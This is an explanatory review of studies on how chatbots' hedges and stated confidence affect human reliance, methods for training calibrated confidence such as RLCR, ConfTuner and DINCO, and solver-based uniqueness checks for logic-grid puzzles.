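
| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
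|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, even though they were random. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, and none of the differences from the unhedged group were statistically significant.

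These averages also allow a rough estimate of how hedging affected reliance on right and wrong answers separately. Suppose people agree with a share *r* of the system's right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Since half of the answers were right,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{r+w}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{r+(1-w)}{2}$$

Solving for *w* gives 67% without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges, while *r* rises from 95% to 98%. These figures are approximate because the published averages come from a statistical model rather than simple counts. They are consistent with an exploratory analysis in which the researchers attributed the gain in accuracy to people relying less on wrong answers.

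A random hedge can have this effect if it makes people check the answer. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. People who check may discover that an answer is wrong, and will usually keep it if it is right. Accuracy in this group was almost the same on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges may also have made people warier of the system in general.

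Even participants who saw first-person hedges did no better than those who had no AI, and they were less inclined to use the system again. A company that judges its chatbot by how much people want to use it would therefore have a reason to avoid the wording that helped participants most. Human raters may also prefer firm replies, which would further discourage hedging.

Both wording experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. People now have more experience of chatbots and may read their hedges differently.

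### Access to a wrong answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to AI makes people less willing to leave a question unanswered. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some had access to answers from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash. Everyone could reply "I don't know" or leave the question blank.

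The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong, so the results don't show how accurate people are with AI help in general. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the questions correctly, but all three failed on the hardest one.

The table shows results for participants who had no money at stake. Studies 1a and 1b did not report accuracy.

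| Study | How AI advice appeared | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request, pre-recorded | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request, pre-recorded | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | On request, pre-recorded | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Across the conditions without stakes, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Filling in blanks with wrong answers could not reduce the number of correct ones, so some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

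In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Only a small part of this increase could come from people who, without AI, would have withheld an answer and reported little confidence. Even if everyone who withheld an answer in the group without AI had reported zero, the remaining ratings in that group would have averaged only about 36.

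Studies 2 to 4 also tested what happened when people could win or lose money. A correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and withholding an answer cost nothing. With money at stake, participants with access to AI asked it for advice somewhat less often and were more accurate, but they still withheld far fewer answers than people without AI. In Study 3, where a reminder of the stakes came with every question, people with AI withheld 8% of answers and got 16% right, while people without it withheld 41% and got 27% right. Over six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without.

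Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the tool was unreliable, the drop in withheld answers can't be explained as sensible delegation. But a participant who had found chatbots reliable on other subjects had some reason to trust this one. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently if the advice were usually right.

The experiments also can't show how much the confident style contributed. Participants saw either the model's answers or no answers, and no group saw the same answers with hedges. People might have followed the advice because it sounded confident, because they trusted AI, or because any answer seemed better than none. IBM's online publication, IBM Think, interviewed Capraro and notes that the study did not test uncertainty labels, source links or other safeguards.

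The researchers counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so a participant who copied the model's suggestion but marked it as doubtful did not count as withholding judgement. Confidence ratings suggest that most people with AI access were not very doubtful, but the researchers collected these ratings only in Study 2.

### Confidence read from speed and reputation

People also attribute confidence to a machine that expresses none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the chooser seemed, from 0 to 100.

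The robot and the person had the same pattern of accuracy and response times, because the researchers generated their choices in the same way, but participants gave the robot an average rating of 54 and the person 46. In a later experiment where only the label differed, the "computer algorithm" got 57 and the person 48. The gap shrank to four points when the task was to pick the country with the larger or smaller population. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, there was no overall difference.

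The psychologists, from the University of Waterloo and University College London, suspected that people expect machines to be good at some tasks and so assume they are confident. To test this, they first showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the two equally accurate. Participants still rated the one that had been more accurate as slightly more confident (59 versus 55).

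These impressions probably affect what people do. In another of the experiments, participants made their own choice and then received advice. When the advice disagreed with their choice, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm as if it came from a person. This experiment did not measure perceived confidence, so participants may simply have believed that the algorithm was more accurate.

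None of the robots or algorithms was a chatbot, and none produced text. If the effect carries over to chatbots, a plain sentence from one would seem more certain than the same sentence from a stranger, and removing words such as "definitely" would not be enough to make an answer seem neutral.

Participants also thought that faster choices were more confident, whether a person or a robot made them. However, the earlier paper *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (2020) found, in seven studies with 1,928 participants, that people judged slow predictions to be less accurate when they came from algorithms but more accurate when they came from humans.

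Chatbots may be closer to humans in this respect. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. That impression can mislead, since o1-preview usually produced longer reasoning on the ZebraLogic puzzles it got wrong than on the ones it solved.

### When a hedge improves decisions

A hedge can make readers less likely to accept wrong answers (over-reliance), but it can also make them more likely to reject right ones (under-reliance). Whether decisions improve overall depends on how often the hedged answers are right and on what readers do instead of accepting them.

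Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A reader accepts every unhedged answer and replaces every hedged one with the result of their own research. If the chatbot hedges *H* answers, a share *a* of which are right, and the reader's research is right for a share *q* of those questions, the number of correct decisions changes by

$$H\,(q - a)$$

Hedging therefore helps this reader only if their own research is more accurate than the hedged answers. The next table compares hedges placed at random with hedges placed mostly on wrong answers.

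| | Hedged answers | Correct decisions if research is 40% accurate | Correct decisions if research is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | None | 70 | 70 |
| Random hedges | 35 right, 15 wrong | 55 | 80 |
| Targeted hedges | 10 right, 20 wrong | 72 | 87 |

When hedges are random, the reader who researches poorly corrects 6 of the 15 wrong answers but replaces 21 of the 35 right ones with errors. Targeted hedges help both readers because only a third of the hedged answers are right. Targeted hedges are also realistic, since their AUROC as a confidence signal is 0.76, within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions.

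The same rule helps explain why the two wording experiments had different results. In the medical study, the system was right 50% of the time and people without AI 74% of the time, so even random hedges could improve decisions by sending people to other sources. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, participants were less accurate than the model when they rejected its answers, so more doubt could not improve their choices.

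A reader who can't check an answer may still benefit from a hedge by leaving the question open. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, as with the 10-cent stakes, a reader who accepts all 100 answers, 70 of them right, scores 70 − 30 = 40. A reader who accepts only the unhedged answers scores 60 − 10 = 50 if the hedges are targeted, but 35 − 15 = 20 if they are random.

Checking also takes time. Participants in the medical study spent an average of 2.23 minutes on answers with impersonal hedges and 1.84 minutes on the others in the same group. The extra time may be worthwhile for a medical question but not for trivia. For a logic grid with a unique solution, checking the table against the clues is quick and reliable, so even a poorly targeted warning is likely to be worth heeding.

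## Methods for making expressed confidence track correctness

Hedges help readers most when they appear mainly on wrong answers, but chatbots seldom hedge that way by default. Remedies mentioned in earlier sections include MetaFaith's prompts, steering a model's activations, attributing the answer to the user, and deducting points for errors in benchmarks. Other researchers have trained models to state their confidence more accurately, or adjusted the stated confidence afterward. For logic puzzles, a separate program can check the answer.

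### A penalty that is smallest at the true probability

Training a model to state its confidence requires a numerical penalty for bad figures. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong, so on average it is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *c*, and the squared term is zero only when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If *p* is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.33 for stating 90%. These are the Brier scores of the first section's imaginary Model B and Model A, respectively.

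Statisticians call a penalty a proper scoring rule if its average is lowest when stated confidence equals the probability of being right. Some reasonable-looking penalties, such as the gap between confidence and outcome, lack this property. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average gap is 0.48 at 60% confidence but only 0.40 at 100%. Training on that penalty would teach a model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

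### Training the confidence figure

A language model doesn't output *c* directly, but has a probability for each figure it might write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, therefore average the Brier penalty over those figures. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model writes the number *i* on a scale from 0 to *N*, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

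Suppose a model has answered wrongly and would write "90%" with probability 0.8 and "50%" with probability 0.2. The loss is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.5², or about 0.70. If the two figures were equally likely, the loss would be 0.53, so training shifts probability towards "50%". The researchers prove that the expected loss is smallest when the model always writes the available figure closest to the true chance of being right.

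ConfTuner needs only one answer to each question, marked right or wrong, whereas Lin and colleagues had to work out a target percentage for each type of question in their 2022 arithmetic experiment. ConfTuner was trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts, and training took about four minutes on four graphics cards. The table shows results before and after training. The results for unfamiliar questions are averaged over four other sets, covering school mathematics, trivia, multi-step yes-or-no questions and common misconceptions.

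| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, familiar | 36.2% → 33.2% | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unfamiliar | 65.6% → 63.6% | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, familiar | 29.0% → 28.6% | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unfamiliar | 63.7% → 63.0% | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B, familiar | 31.6% → 30.4% | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 |
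| Ministral 8B, unfamiliar | 59.5% → 59.1% | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Calibration improved in every row and accuracy fell by at most 3 points, but Qwen remained far too confident even on the kind of question it had trained on. Discrimination improved less consistently. On the yes-or-no questions, Ministral gave lower percentages, which reduced its ECE from 0.28 to 0.18, but they separated correct from incorrect answers no better than before, with AUROC staying near chance (0.513 before and 0.515 after).

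Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary wording. When Li and colleagues told the trained Llama model to express uncertainty in its answer, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", which GPT-4o converted to percentages. Under this instruction, training lowered the average ECE from 0.191 to 0.148 and raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.682. These results don't show whether the trained model would hedge any better without the instruction.

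### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from it. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its average are

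$$R = z - (c-z)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The best confidence is again *c* = *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². This reward grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the point for a correct answer and the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules allow the same trick even when correct answers earn a point. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero.

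Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, once on HotpotQA and once on mathematics. Their HotpotQA questions came with supporting paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The "familiar" columns below show results on the kind of question used in training, and the "unfamiliar" columns show averages over five or six other question sets.

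| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before HotpotQA training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Before maths training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
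| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated percentages were no better than chance for telling wrong answers from right ones, and its calibration on unfamiliar questions was worse than before. RLCR gave almost the same accuracy on familiar questions, with much better confidence figures. But an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar questions is still high, as the researchers acknowledge, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

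RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before the percentage. This helped, but the reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. On HotpotQA, asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

### Confidence habits from before the training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken what a model already writes. Wang and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper, sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly switched between a few high confidence values.

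Their explanation comes from the formula for the training update. Suppose a model writes confidence figure *i* with probability $\pi_i$, that this figure earns an average reward $u_i$, and that the average over all figures is *J*. The push on figure *i* is then

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If "30%" is the best confidence figure but the model writes it only once in a thousand responses, the factor of 0.001 makes the push towards it tiny. The effect also appeared in testing, where accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier mathematics set to a harder one, but average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

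The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 40%, so right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 40%. The training set contains the same number of responses for each target level, so low targets are common. The model learns reasoning only from the correct responses, but it learns confidence from all of them.

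With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On unfamiliar general questions, its ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but its AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Its accuracy rose by nearly two points on both kinds of question. Four other reinforcement-learning methods also improved on both.

On the unfamiliar questions, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's percentages were therefore closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for identifying its errors.

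### A planned experiment that failed

A shortage of low-confidence examples also explains a negative result on Gemma 3 4B, the small model whose stated confidence was near the maximum on almost every trivia question. In April 2026, Cacioli reported an attempt to fix this, with the method and stopping conditions registered in advance. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

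Under the plan, the training set included only questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training it on false statements. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the registered rules required the project to stop.

Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions in an exploratory analysis, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same percentages shuffled between questions scored 0.501, so learning the answer format can't explain the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because the two reported scores differ by 0.22, which is outside the interval reported for the improvement (0.13 to 0.20).

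The retrained model almost always stated its confidence as 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% of the time when it said 95%, so both figures were about 18 points too extreme. A reader could use them as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but not as probabilities. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. It had dropped just as much when the training set left out the wrong answers, so those answers probably weren't the main cause.

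Accuracy on MMLU, which was not part of the training, apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much about law and physics from two thousand trivia questions. A change in how it wrote its answers may account for much of the increase. Cacioli calls the result suggestive and says it needs replication.

### A final percentage or a warning along the way

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, April 2026) compares two ways for a model to express uncertainty. In one, the model states its confidence as a percentage at the end of its response, after it has settled on an answer. In the other, the model is trained to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, when a program could still look up a fact.

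The researchers reward the final percentage, *c*, with 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to RLCR's reward. Accuracy on factual questions rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of errors they classified as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

For the marker, the rewards are:

| | No marker | Marker |
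|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

A response with probability *p* of being correct scores 7*p* − 2 on average without the uncertainty marker and 3.5*p* with it. Adding the marker therefore raises the average score when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. This sets a threshold for expressing doubt but gives the model no reason to distinguish an answer with a 10% chance of being correct from one with a 50% chance.

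The trained model placed its first marker at points throughout the reasoning rather than just before the end. One system used the markers and a probe of the model's activations to decide when to look something up. In that system, the share of wrong answers sent for a lookup rose from 15.1% to 88.2%. Of the answers it sent, 83.2% were wrong.

Average accuracy over six sets of questions also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but probably because of better formatting. The scoring program reads a final answer line, which the original model wrote in only 58.9% of its responses and the trained model in 99.9%. Dividing each model's accuracy by its share of responses with that line shows that about 30% of the original model's were correct, compared with 29% of the trained model's.

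Guo and colleagues treat the percentage and the marker as complementary and don't score them on a common measure. The percentage is useful for deciding whether to trust a finished answer. In a logic grid puzzle, a marker might show which step the model was guessing at, if the reader or a program can see the reasoning.

### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Users and outside developers usually can't retrain a chatbot, but they can ask it further questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, observe that a model may accept any claim it is given about an unfamiliar subject. It might give 60% confidence to the statement that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990, although at most one of these dates can be right.

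Their method, DINCO, has the model produce alternatives to its answer and rate each one in a separate request. If $c_0$ is the confidence in the original answer and $c_i$ the confidence in each alternative, the corrected figure is

$$\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i\right)}$$

The weights $w_i$ come from a small language model that compares the statements. They reduce the influence of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. If every weight is 1, an answer rated 90% with alternatives rated 80%, 70% and 60% drops to 0.9/3.0, or 30%. With two alternatives rated 5% each, it stays at 90%. DINCO then averages this figure with the share of answers that agree with the original when the model is asked the same question repeatedly.

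| Model and questions | Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | Probability of "Yes" for its answer | 0.240 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | Agreement of ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, hard short questions | Probability of "Yes" for its answer | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1, hard short questions | Agreement of ten samples | 0.220 | 0.750 |
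| GPT-4.1, hard short questions | DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1, hard short questions | DINCO, written percentages only | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCO makes about ten requests per question, roughly as many as the sampling method. On the trivia questions, the sampling method did worse than DINCO even with 100 samples. On biographies split into separate claims, DINCO also reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.433 to 0.076.

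The last row is closest to what a user could do in a chat window, without access to token probabilities. In that setting, DINCO was better calibrated than plain agreement between samples but clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A user who wants to find errors may do better by asking the question several times and comparing the answers.

In principle, the correction suits logic grids, because two different tables can't both be the unique solution. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of two tables, the correction lowers both to 50%, or further if the model also gives some confidence to other tables. The tie could still mean either that the model can't tell which table fits the clues or that both tables fit them.

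### From a percentage to a hedge

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites answers with hedges that match an improved confidence estimate, much as Mielke and colleagues did for BlenderBot. At 60% confidence, for example, "The bridge opened in 1886" might become "The bridge probably opened in 1886".

An outside rewriter can use the same phrase for the same percentage on every subject. Liu and Cohan found that models don't do this by themselves. But the rewriter adds no information about correctness. If the estimate for a wrong answer is 95%, the rewritten answer will still sound confident, and if every answer has the same estimate, they will all get the same hedge.

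### Checking a puzzle for a second solution

For constraint puzzles, a program called a solver can determine what a confidence percentage only estimates. It searches for an assignment that satisfies a list of formal constraints, and it can also prove that none exists. To test whether a puzzle has exactly one solution, someone translates the clues into constraints and runs the solver. If it finds a solution, they add a constraint that rules out that solution and run it again. If the second run finds another solution, the puzzle is underdetermined. If it finds none, the first solution is the only one.

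Here is the procedure on the three-house puzzle without clue 3, where only Peter's and Eric's hobbies are open.

| Run | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The five remaining clues | Peter gardens, Eric is the photographer |
| 2 | The same, but not the first table | Peter is the photographer, Eric gardens |
| 3 | The same, but neither table | No solution |

The second run shows that the clues allow more than one solution, and the third shows that there are exactly two. The program can report the seven cells on which the tables agree as certain and leave the other two open. With clue 3 restored, the second run finds no solution. With the extra clue that puts Arnold in house 3, even the first run finds none.

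A program can find which cells the clues force without listing every solution, which would be impractical for a large puzzle with millions of them. It takes one solution and, for each cell, searches for another solution in which that cell is different. If none exists, the clues force that cell. For the three-house puzzle, this takes at most nine more searches. A chatbot that attached these results to its table would have a reason to be firm about some cells and not others.

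### A language model that translates and a solver that solves

Few people would write the constraints by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In *Logic.py*, a system from Meta (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025), the model first defines a data structure for the answer, with one entry per house and a list of allowed values for each attribute. Next, it writes one or more conditions for each clue. For a clue that Bob uses a certain phone, the condition picks out the house whose occupant is Bob and requires that phone in its entry. A solver then looks for values that meet all the conditions.

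This method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles from 24.9% to 91.4%. The model no longer has to search through candidate tables and only has to interpret each clue. If the conditions contradict each other, the system discards them and starts again. But the solver looks for any table that meets the conditions, so if the model leaves out a clue, the system can return an arbitrary solution to an easier puzzle.

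*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that the solution is unique. Solving an exact cover problem means selecting options that together cover every item on a list exactly once. Here the items include the table's cells and the clues. The system prompts the language model to loosen its translation if the solver finds no solution, and to revise its reading of the clues if the solver finds several. The system accepts only a unique solution and stops after a fixed number of attempts.

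The table gives the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles solved with three versions of Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model than the one Kesseli and colleagues used.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Model alone | Logic.py | Exact cover, no feedback | Exact cover, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 52.7 | 68.0 | 82.6 | 84.9 |
| Instruct | 66.1 | 80.2 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| Thinking | 27.5 | 45.1 | 3.3 | 10.3 |

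With the hybrid version, most of the gain came from the solver and little from the feedback. On the largest puzzles, the model alone solved none, while the full system solved 51.5%. With the instruct version, the system did no better than the model alone, because the translations were often faulty. The thinking version may have run out of tokens, since the researchers limited each response to 4,096. Skaisgiris and colleagues write that their method beat the other solver-based ones in every setting except the 4B instruct version, but in their results Logic.py also beat it with the thinking version.

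The feedback depends on every puzzle having exactly one solution, which is true for ZebraLogic. If a user entered the three-house puzzle without clue 3, a faithful translation would have two solutions, and the system would prompt the model to change the translation. The model might then add a condition that isn't in the puzzle, and the solver would return a unique table that the clues don't justify. If a puzzle isn't known to have a unique solution, a system should be able to report a second solution instead of treating it as a translation error.

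### A wrong table with a proof behind it

A solver guarantees only that a table fits the constraints it received, and those constraints may not match the clues. For example, three clues in the original three-house puzzle contain the word "not", and the model could drop it from one of them during translation.

| Clue with "not" dropped | Solutions found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Arnold lives in house 1 | One | Wrong table, accepted |
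| 3: The photographer lives in house 1 | One | Wrong table, accepted |
| 6: The milk drinker lives in house 2 | Two | Error detected |

The uniqueness check catches only the third mistake. The other two produce the wrong tables from the section on logic grids, and each table now comes with a valid proof that it is the only solution to the puzzle as translated. If a chatbot reported "verified by a solver", users would be less likely to suspect the error than before.

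A second, independent translation would expose some of these mistakes, because the two versions would lead to different tables. Checking the table against the clues in their original wording is more direct. Comparing the second wrong table with the original clue 3 is enough to reveal the error.
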